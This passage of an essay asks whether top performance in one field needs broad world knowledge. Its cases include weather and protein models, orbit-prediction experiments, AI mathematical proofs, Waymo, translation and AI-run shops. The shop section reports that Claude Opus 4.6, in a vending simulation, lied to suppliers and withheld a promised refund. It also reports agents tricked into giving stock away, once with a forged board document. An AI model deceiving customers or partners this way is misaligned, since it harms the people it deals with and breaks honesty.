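Traditional weather models calculate how air, heat and moisture will move by solving the equations of physics on a supercomputer. GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, takes in temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe, both now and six hours earlier, and predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. It uses its own output as the input for the next step. It learned this from about four decades of past weather. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces many possible forecasts, which lets forecasters estimate how likely each outcome is.

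According to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), AI models of this kind consistently match or beat the best physics-based models up to about two weeks ahead, and they run far faster and more cheaply. Some are already in operational use. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of a storm's path have a lead of more than a day over those of the best global models, so its four-day forecast is at least as good as their three-day one. It also predicts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model, despite using a much coarser grid. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center quickly adopted it.

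*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares GenCast and two newer models, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational AI models beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger relative margin near cyclones than across the whole globe. Early critics had expected cyclones to be a weak point for AI models.

AI weather models do get some of their physics indirectly. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which forecasters fill by combining the readings with a physics-based model. The AI models learned from these reconstructions and usually start each forecast from a similar one. They can work without physics equations partly because another program has already used them, much as Hayek's factory owner can ignore the flooded mine because other people know about it.

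### Altered binding sites

A system might predict protein structures well because it has learned the forces between atoms, or because it has learned which arrangements usually occur. To find out which, Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on proteins they had changed so that a molecule should no longer fit.

Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. In three separate tests, the researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which is tiny and removes most of the attraction; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; or with amino acids of roughly opposite size and polarity. After the glycine change, all four models still predicted the same position for ATP. After the other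 two, some models shifted it a little but still tended to place it in the old pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Masters and colleagues also ran detailed physical simulations, in which ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time with the normal protein and 42% of the time with glycine, so leaving it there was a defensible prediction. With the bulky or opposite amino acids, the simulated ATP was never in the pocket, so the co-folding models were plainly wrong to leave it there.

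CDK2 was in the models' training data, but memorizing it can't fully explain the mistake, because three of the four models also made it with MEK1, a protein they had not seen. The researchers then altered 285 protein complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, it predicted the original position for 78% of the unaltered complexes and for 42% to 52% of the altered ones. Masters and colleagues think the cause may be the related sequences and known structures that the models look up. Changing a dozen amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the model receives nearly the same information as before.

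The models do seem to have learned some chemistry. In another test, the researchers gradually attached methyl groups to glucose, which made it larger and less able to form the bonds that hold it in its protein. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out of the binding pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers treated as the right response. In their simulations, however, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time. When they gave ATP a positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of it away, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

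AlphaFold 3 can beat a physics-based program on ordinary proteins even though its model of physics is patchy. A drug designer may still need the physics it lacks, because tumours often become resistant to a drug through a change at the site where the drug binds. A model that ignores such changes would predict that the drug still binds.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather models have a similar problem with "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. In an earlier study, *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created gray swans artificially. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without category 3 to 5 cyclones. They tested both on recent category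 5 storms.

Although the two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast a category 5 storm accurately. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not generalize from them to stronger ones. A physics-based model doesn't depend on past examples in this way, since it uses the same equations for weak and strong cyclones. The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because strong cyclones are such a small part of the world's weather.

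The model did better in a third experiment, in which the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. It had some success in forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. In a 2026 follow-up, the researchers found a similar result for the record rainfall that flooded Dubai in April 2024. GraphCast predicted it about a week ahead, although its training data contained nothing comparable for that region. The researchers attribute this to similar storms in other parts of the world. The models therefore do more than memorise local weather, since they can apply a pattern in a new place, but they have trouble extending it to storms stronger than any they were trained on.

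Other tests also find weaknesses in rare cases. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese model, predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did poorly on storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking extremes. Accurate AI models can also lack the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance grows until it changes the weather far away. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) considers whether this is an advantage or a flaw.

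Some physical relationships survive training. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the operational models predicted storm strengths close to those in older weather records, even after further training on newer data from the European centre. But once the comparison accounted for this difference in storm strength, the models' relationship between wind speed and air pressure matched the one in the newer data.

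### Orbits without gravity

Astronomy provides a clear test of how little a good predictor can understand. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI model that had learned to predict planets' positions would also learn the law of gravity.

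They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

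F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. A model that had already learned this relationship should need only a few examples to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave their model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and three did not include distance. For a comparison model that was given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law every time.

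The strange formulas may exaggerate the failure. A search program has to return some formula, even if the predictions it is fitting are just inaccurate and follow no law. The model may also have contained information about gravity, although the experiment shows that it didn't use any when learning a closely related task. But a second test supports the main result. The researchers trained the model on 100 small data sets whose answers depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones.

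The task also never required Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a simple ellipse, and a model that had learned to continue ellipses could score almost perfectly. In 2023, other researchers had recovered the law of gravity from orbits by building Newton's laws of motion into their model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to Vafa and colleagues' experiment, also looks for the explanation in a model's built-in assumptions, which affect what it learns from the same data.

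Vafa and colleagues found that models taught to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also kept roughly the information their task required. When asked to reconstruct the board, one model often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The models that kept more of the board did better on new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more pieces. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent needs an accurate model to achieve many different goals, but much less to achieve a single one.

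### Predictors in other people's plans

These tests support the partial-model view more strongly than the systems' high scores do. AlphaFold 3 and the weather models became the best available predictors for most ordinary cases even though they omit people, institutions, and part of the physics of their own subjects. To improve further, they will probably need more physics or better examples of rare events, and nothing in their errors suggests that they would benefit from psychology or law.

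Scientific prediction systems that know one subject are a counterexample to the inference version of the whole-world argument, at least where the data contain few traces of people. They are weaker evidence against MIRI's version, which is about medicine and unlimited improvement.

The consequence version is about systems that plan, and AlphaFold doesn't plan. People decide which protein to target, make the molecule, test it in animals and persuade a regulator to allow a trial. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to this dependence on laboratory work. AlphaFold doesn't need to model the regulator because drug companies employ people who know about regulators. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI working only on observations it had not influenced could be narrower than one doing active science.

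Similarly, WeatherNext Cyclones can predict that a hurricane will reach a city in four days, but officials have to decide whether to order an evacuation. That decision depends on how many people own cars, how long the roads will take to clear and whether residents still trust the warnings after a false alarm. If developers scored the system on lives saved instead of the storm's position, these facts would affect its score.

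But this reply can also prove too much, because if other people can supply all the knowledge that a predictor lacks, they could do the same for a planner with a limited job. A city government might give an evacuation planner the number of cars and the expected share of people who will refuse to leave. The planner would need to predict people's behaviour itself only if those figures were missing, out of date or likely to change in response to its orders.

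### General models that design proteins

The newest work in protein science partly reverses the trend towards specialists. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The main experiment was to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 first proposed how a minibinder might fit one target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow this.

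The laboratory company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Eighteen of the 35 successes were on the protein IL-17A and only one was on TrkA, but each of the five targets had at least one (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, and a specialist model called SolubleMPNN chose amino acid sequences that should fold into them. Two more specialists, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then predicted which candidates were worth making. The 10.9% success rate therefore belongs to the combined system, and it doesn't show how many of GPT-6.2's designs would have worked without the specialists.

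In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 did choose sequences itself, rewriting proteins with known structures. It redesigned the binding loops in six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target. This task is easier because the original shape already works.

The table compares the minibinder result with those of specialist design systems.

| Designs | Share that bound in the laboratory |
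|---|---|
| GPT-6.2's minibinders, with specialist help | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, as its original paper reported | 19% |
| Biohub's minibinders | 36% to 88%, depending on the target |
| Biohub's antibody-derived designs | 15% to 29%, depending on the target |
| A pooled collection of 3,532 designs for 13 targets | 11.1% |

The RFdiffusion figure comes from 凤凰网. The figures for Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, come from The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026), and those for the pooled collection come from Anthropic. The rates are only roughly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others and a team that makes only its most promising designs will report a higher rate. Still, the best specialist results are several times better than GPT-6.2's. ESMFold2, which helped to select GPT-6.2's designs, is part of Biohub's system.

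The general models look stronger on computer benchmarks. When designing proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L. But AlphaFold 3, a stronger specialist than DiffDock-L, had already reached 81% to 93% on a version of the same benchmark. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the answers because the test structures were public.

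The general models did worst at AlphaFold's original task, predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a score below 0.5 usually means the overall fold is wrong. A model can evidently have extensive knowledge of people, law, history and textbook biology without the detailed patterns that a specialist model learns from protein data.

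GPT-6.2's broad training probably helped in other ways. Researchers could tell it in plain language where a protein should attach or how many coils it should have, and it could write whatever program the task needed. These are general skills, like those behind the models' success in mathematics. They fit Yudkowsky's argument about shared machinery better than the idea that protein design requires knowledge of institutions. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which researchers used its Claude Science system to compare how well specialist models filter protein designs. ESMFold2-Fast was better than AlphaFold 3 at ranking the successful designs, and a combination of three specialist models was better still.

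Specialist design systems are in one respect a better counterexample than AlphaFold, because they choose proteins for what the proteins will do, which makes them closer to planners. They do this well without any model of society, but the only consequence they account for is whether a protein binds. Faisal notes that OpenAI's results also cover only binding, with no data on toxicity or on whether the proteins do anything useful once attached.

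*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a planner that goes a little further. GPT-5 proposed experiments on how to make proteins outside living cells, an automated laboratory built with Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose what to try next. The cost of producing protein fell by 40%. The system did active science and took its own earlier actions into account, but its measure of success was still a number that the laboratory could calculate. GPT-5 has knowledge of far more than chemistry, so a fair test of the whole-world claim would give the same problem to an equally capable planner without that wider knowledge.

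## Tasks once thought to need general knowledge

Since at least the 1950s, people have predicted that certain tasks would need a machine with something like human general knowledge. In a 2021 write-up of his views, published in his follow-up exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo observed that such predictions had a poor record. AI had met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected. The method that beat people at chess was nearly useless for real-world tasks, and Ngo thought the more flexible systems for Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding were also far from generalising to anything else. He expected the trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

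Chess, theorem proving, driving, translation and shopkeeping are a reasonable test of whether excelling at one domain requires modeling the whole world, because they differ in what stops the rest of the world from affecting the task. In chess and formal proof, the rules stop it. In driving, people limit what a car must handle by choosing the roads and helping when it gets stuck. Nothing sets such limits for a translator who accepts any text or a shopkeeper who deals with whoever comes in.

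### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and it scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

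Hofstadter had reasoned from how people play. A strong human player looks at few positions and relies on judgement, which seems to draw on the rest of the player's thinking. Deep Blue could replace much of that judgement with search because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, so a program can try a billion moves in memory and get every resulting position right. Hofstadter had already changed his mind by 1996, when he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought. He compared a machine's way of playing to flying without flapping wings.

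His mistake is weak evidence about tasks where nobody can calculate the results of an action so exactly. Even chess is closed only if the program can only submit legal moves, since a player at a real table has other options, such as bribing the referee.

### The famous proofs of 2026

Formal mathematics is closed in much the same way. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, and nothing outside the proof affects the result. In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted that a narrow system might become superhuman at formal mathematics. Ngo went beyond Yudkowsky's "shallow mind" and imagined a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands nothing else. He suggested that it might learn from a contest in which one AI posed theorems and another tried to prove them.

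For a time, specialized systems seemed likely to master olympiad mathematics before general ones did. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof had learned largely by proving statements in the formal language Lean, and people had to translate the problems into Lean for it. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

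The first of the famous results of 2026 came in May. If someone places n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number could grow only slightly faster than n itself. OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least

n^(1 + δ)

such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had built his best arrangement from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more pairs at the right distance.

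OpenAI said the result came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a large language model trained for general reasoning.

The proof did depend on wide knowledge of mathematics, but it used no facts about people or institutions. Geometers were surprised that algebraic number theory was relevant to the question, so a system that knew only geometry would probably have missed the connection. By the definition used here, number theory is off-domain knowledge if the domain is geometry, but not if it is all of mathematics.

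In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Researchers had given different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents to the most promising one and passed useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean.

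There is good reason to think the model behind the agents was general-purpose, though OpenAI did not call it that this time. The company reported unprecedented scores on its benchmarks "including mathematics", so it tested other subjects too. In October it published hundreds more results from an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies this model as the one behind the Navier–Stokes work, and the company said it was preparing to release it to scientists.

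*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, rather than from thousands of agents. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI classed 63% of them as full solutions, and most of the rest settled special cases.

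The best-known proof came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that several independent checking programs confirmed every step the next day. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry.

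Claude is a general language model, but Tao refers only to "an internal AI model", which may have had far more mathematical training than the public versions. An unreleased research version of Claude had already made progress on a related problem in August. Anthropic said that result was an unintended by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Alpöge also did part of the work. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof took months of expert guidance, and contrasts this with OpenAI's single prompts. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

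General models, not specialist provers, produced the famous proofs of 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses his remark in comparing mathematics with chess and Go. The comparison may fit the effect on mathematicians, but the machines differ because Deep Blue only played chess, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 models also write software and design proteins.

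None of this rules out the narrow prover that Ngo and Yudkowsky allowed for. The largest AI companies put most of their money and computing power into general models, so specialized provers have not been tested on equal terms. It is also unclear which parts of a general model's training helped it write proofs. Practice at long chains of reasoning probably helped a great deal, but some of the other material, such as housing law, probably didn't help at all.

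In 2021, the prospect of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis did not trouble Yudkowsky, because he saw no path from such a proof to a decisive effect on the world. Williams reports that in November 2026 Yudkowsky called the proof the result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The two remarks are compatible, since a warning sign is useful only if it appears before the harm. A proof from a shallow prover would have been weaker evidence of danger than one from a general model. Williams also considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding.

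### Driving

In July 2021 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was trying to build a car that could drive itself anywhere, wrote that this "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began with a smaller task. By November 2026 its driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. They were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which *Fortune* reported that November.

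Waymo achieved this partly by limiting the conditions its cars must handle. They carry passengers only within chosen service areas, which the company maps in detail beforehand. Because the maps give the position of every lane, kerb, stop sign and crossing, the cars have less to work out from their sensors. Waymo can also add areas one at a time, after testing there, and avoid places where its cars do badly.

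Remote workers handle some of the remaining cases. If cones block a street in a confusing way, the car can send its camera images to a worker, who identifies the open lane. The car keeps driving itself, but the worker's answer may have depended on knowledge of building sites, parades or the police. The car needs only that answer, just as the traffic controller needed only the number of cars arriving at its junction.

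Human help for self-driving cars works best when the cars need it at different times. Suppose 3,000 cars each need a minute of help every ten hours. That averages five minutes of help per minute, so five workers would be just enough. If an unusual event makes 300 cars need help at once, the same five workers need an hour to respond to them all. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many sent a request for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

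A map can also become outdated. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. The company said there were no collisions or injuries.

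A human driver who sees patrol cars holding back a line of traffic understands that the officers want everyone to stay behind them, even if there is room to pass. The Waymo car may have lacked that understanding, or it may have misread the scene. Either way, the crash figures mostly reflect ordinary driving, where quick reactions and constant attention matter a lot, while the freeway pause came from a rare situation in which people had temporarily changed the rules.

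Waymo has turned to general models for help with such situations. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's general model Gemini, which plans the car's path from camera images. In December 2025 the company described a driving system with two parts. One part combines the sensor readings and reacts quickly, while a slower model, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where a sensible driver would turn back even if the lane beside it were clear. Since early 2026 Waymo has also used a simulator based on Genie 3, a general model that generates interactive scenes, to create events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

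Musk's claim therefore looks wrong for driving in mapped cities with remote help available, but it may be partly right for driving anywhere. As the service areas grow, the maps and remote workers have to cover more unusual cases, and Waymo seems to be using general knowledge to handle some of them.

### Translation

The oldest and most carefully argued of these predictions comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s, asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story where Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. He assumed that "pen" could mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages use different words for the two, so a translator has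 to choose.

Readers pick the right meaning of "pen" without noticing because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer work this out. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge that isn't in the text. Neighbouring words can even mislead. A rule that translates "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

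Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". People infer much of what they know rather than storing it, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

He also thought that his colleagues were misjudging their progress. He estimated that the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence had a few tens of thousands of possible combinations of meanings. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left three possible meanings for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations would remain. The program would have eliminated more than 99% of the combinations, but the four remaining words could be the ones that require knowledge of the world. He thought the number of unsettled words was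 actually five or six or more.

Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in some scientific writing, and that whole articles might not contain one. Because some would still appear, he wanted a human editor to correct the machine's output. The editor would have handled the cases the machine could not, much as remote workers do for Waymo. By 1962 he was more pessimistic, writing that fully automatic translation, even of scientific and technical material alone, "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

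Since the 1980s, computer scientists have called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving AI as a whole, and translation was one of the standard examples. They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, where a problem is NP-complete if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in a large class called NP. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn the other problems in NP into it. Nobody has shown how to turn driving or shopkeeping into translation, so claims that a problem is AI-complete have always rested more on intuition than on proof. Yudkowsky used a version of the term in 2021 when he called attempts to limit an AI to answering questions "still AGI-complete in terms of the machinery you have to build".

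For decades, translation programs improved without encyclopedic knowledge. They learned from millions of sentences translated by people and became useful, though they still made mistakes that no informed reader would make. General language models then overtook many of them. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs at WMT, the field's main annual competition. The organisers still warned in the title of their report that machine translation was "not solved yet". In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems in most language pairs.

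Developers still build specialized models. Hunyuan-MT-7B, a small translation model from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked first on automatic scores in 30 of 31 language pairs in 2025. But Tencent made it by training a general language model further on translation, so it had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text before specializing.

Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that translation requires broad knowledge but wrong that machines could not acquire it. A translator of unrestricted text does need to know about toy boxes, because a text can be about anything. Machines acquired his universal encyclopedia in a way he had not considered, as a by-product of being trained to predict what people write. Translation is therefore the best of the five cases for the claim that top performance needs broad knowledge. But like Scott Alexander's perfect text predictor, it is weaker evidence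 about planners that work on something other than text.

If translation had been AI-complete, a model that translated well should also have been able to do most other things people do, but a small shop soon provided a counterexample.

### Running a shop

Running a vending machine involves ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, turned the job into a simulation called Vending-Bench. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and emails suppliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844.

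Some of the model's runs failed badly, which its average doesn't show. In one run it treated the business as closed, and when the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The failure came from losing track of its own situation over a long period, not from misunderstanding people.

Vending-Bench 2, which followed in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by lying to suppliers to get better prices and by promising a customer a refund that it decided not to send.

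Such tactics do rely on some model of how people behave. They also depend on the simulation, where a cheated customer cannot warn friends or call a lawyer. Bad decisions have more serious consequences in a real shop. In the spring of 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money.

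Most of the losses came from the model misreading customers. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When one of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the model began selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online.

An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when about 99% of the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It had been given the relevant fact and could draw the right conclusion but didn't keep acting on it, so more general knowledge would not have fixed the problem.

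A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and was much more profitable, but the model was still easily led into mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters used arguments and a forged board document to get it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

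One of the most effective changes in the second phase was to make the model follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Like maps in driving, these rules reduced the number of situations in which the model had to judge a person's motives. They can't remove all such situations, because anyone can come to a shop with a new story, and customers who find one that works will use it again.

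The models that ran these shops were from 2025 and early 2026, so their mistakes don't show how the models that produced the later proofs would do the same job.

### Whether Ngo's observation has held

Part of Ngo's forecast has come true. AI has become superhuman at some kinds of theorem proving, and very good at programming, before it could do everything people do. He also thought it plausible that AI would pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, while still being far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted this only for restricted versions. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute chats, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. AI still made basic mistakes at other tasks that spring, when Claude was selling tungsten at a loss.

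The rest of the pattern has changed since 2021. Engineers built or trained each of the systems Ngo listed for a single task. The systems that now lead in translation and mathematics were trained on text about nearly every subject. A specialist should have had its best chance in mathematics, where the rules make the task so self-contained. Chess engines, weather models and protein-structure predictors remain specialists, and driving systems are somewhere in between.

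The general models are relatives of GPT-3, which Yudkowsky described in 2021 as "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce a true general intelligence. Ngo expected memorising patterns to lead gradually to understanding, but admitted that he had adopted this view only after seeing the GPT models succeed. The proofs of 2026 fit Ngo's view somewhat better, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because developers have also added a lot of trial-and-error training.

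The record is also biased toward predictions that failed. Chess and translation are famous because somebody confidently declared them out of reach and was wrong. A task that does need general knowledge would have stayed unsolved for longer, and fewer people would cite it.

General models could be winning for reasons mostly unrelated to what each task requires. A company that sells one model for every purpose can spend far more on it than anyone would spend on a theorem prover. Mathematicians write in ordinary language, so a model that reads well can learn from every textbook and paper, while AlphaProof needed its problems in Lean. Alternatively, learning one subject may help a model with others, as Yudkowsky's argument about shared machinery implies.

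## Whether training on other subjects improves performance in one

Researchers can check whether learning one subject helps with another by training similar models on different combinations of data. If a model predicts legal documents better after training on law and general text than after training on law alone, something in the general text was useful, though it is harder to find out what.

### How a mixture experiment works

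A **data mixture** is the set of proportions in which developers combine different kinds of training data. In a typical experiment, researchers fix the size of the model and the total amount of training, and vary only the share of data that comes from the domain. For example, suppose every model reads 100 billion tokens, but one reads only legal text while another reads 50 billion tokens of law and 50 billion of everything else. The researchers then measure each model's loss on legal documents it has not seen, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Since the total is fixed, adding general text means removing legal text, so the general text helps only if it improves the model's predictions more than the legal text it replaced would have.

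Training a large model on every possible mixture would cost too much, so researchers fit a formula to small models and extrapolate. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used this one:

loss = E + 1 / (Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and hᵢ is the share of data from domain i. Cᵢ measures how useful that data is for the target domain, and the remaining letters are constants. The researchers fitted the formula to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its predictions of the losses of 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were then off by an average of 0.3% to 4.5%, depending on the domain.

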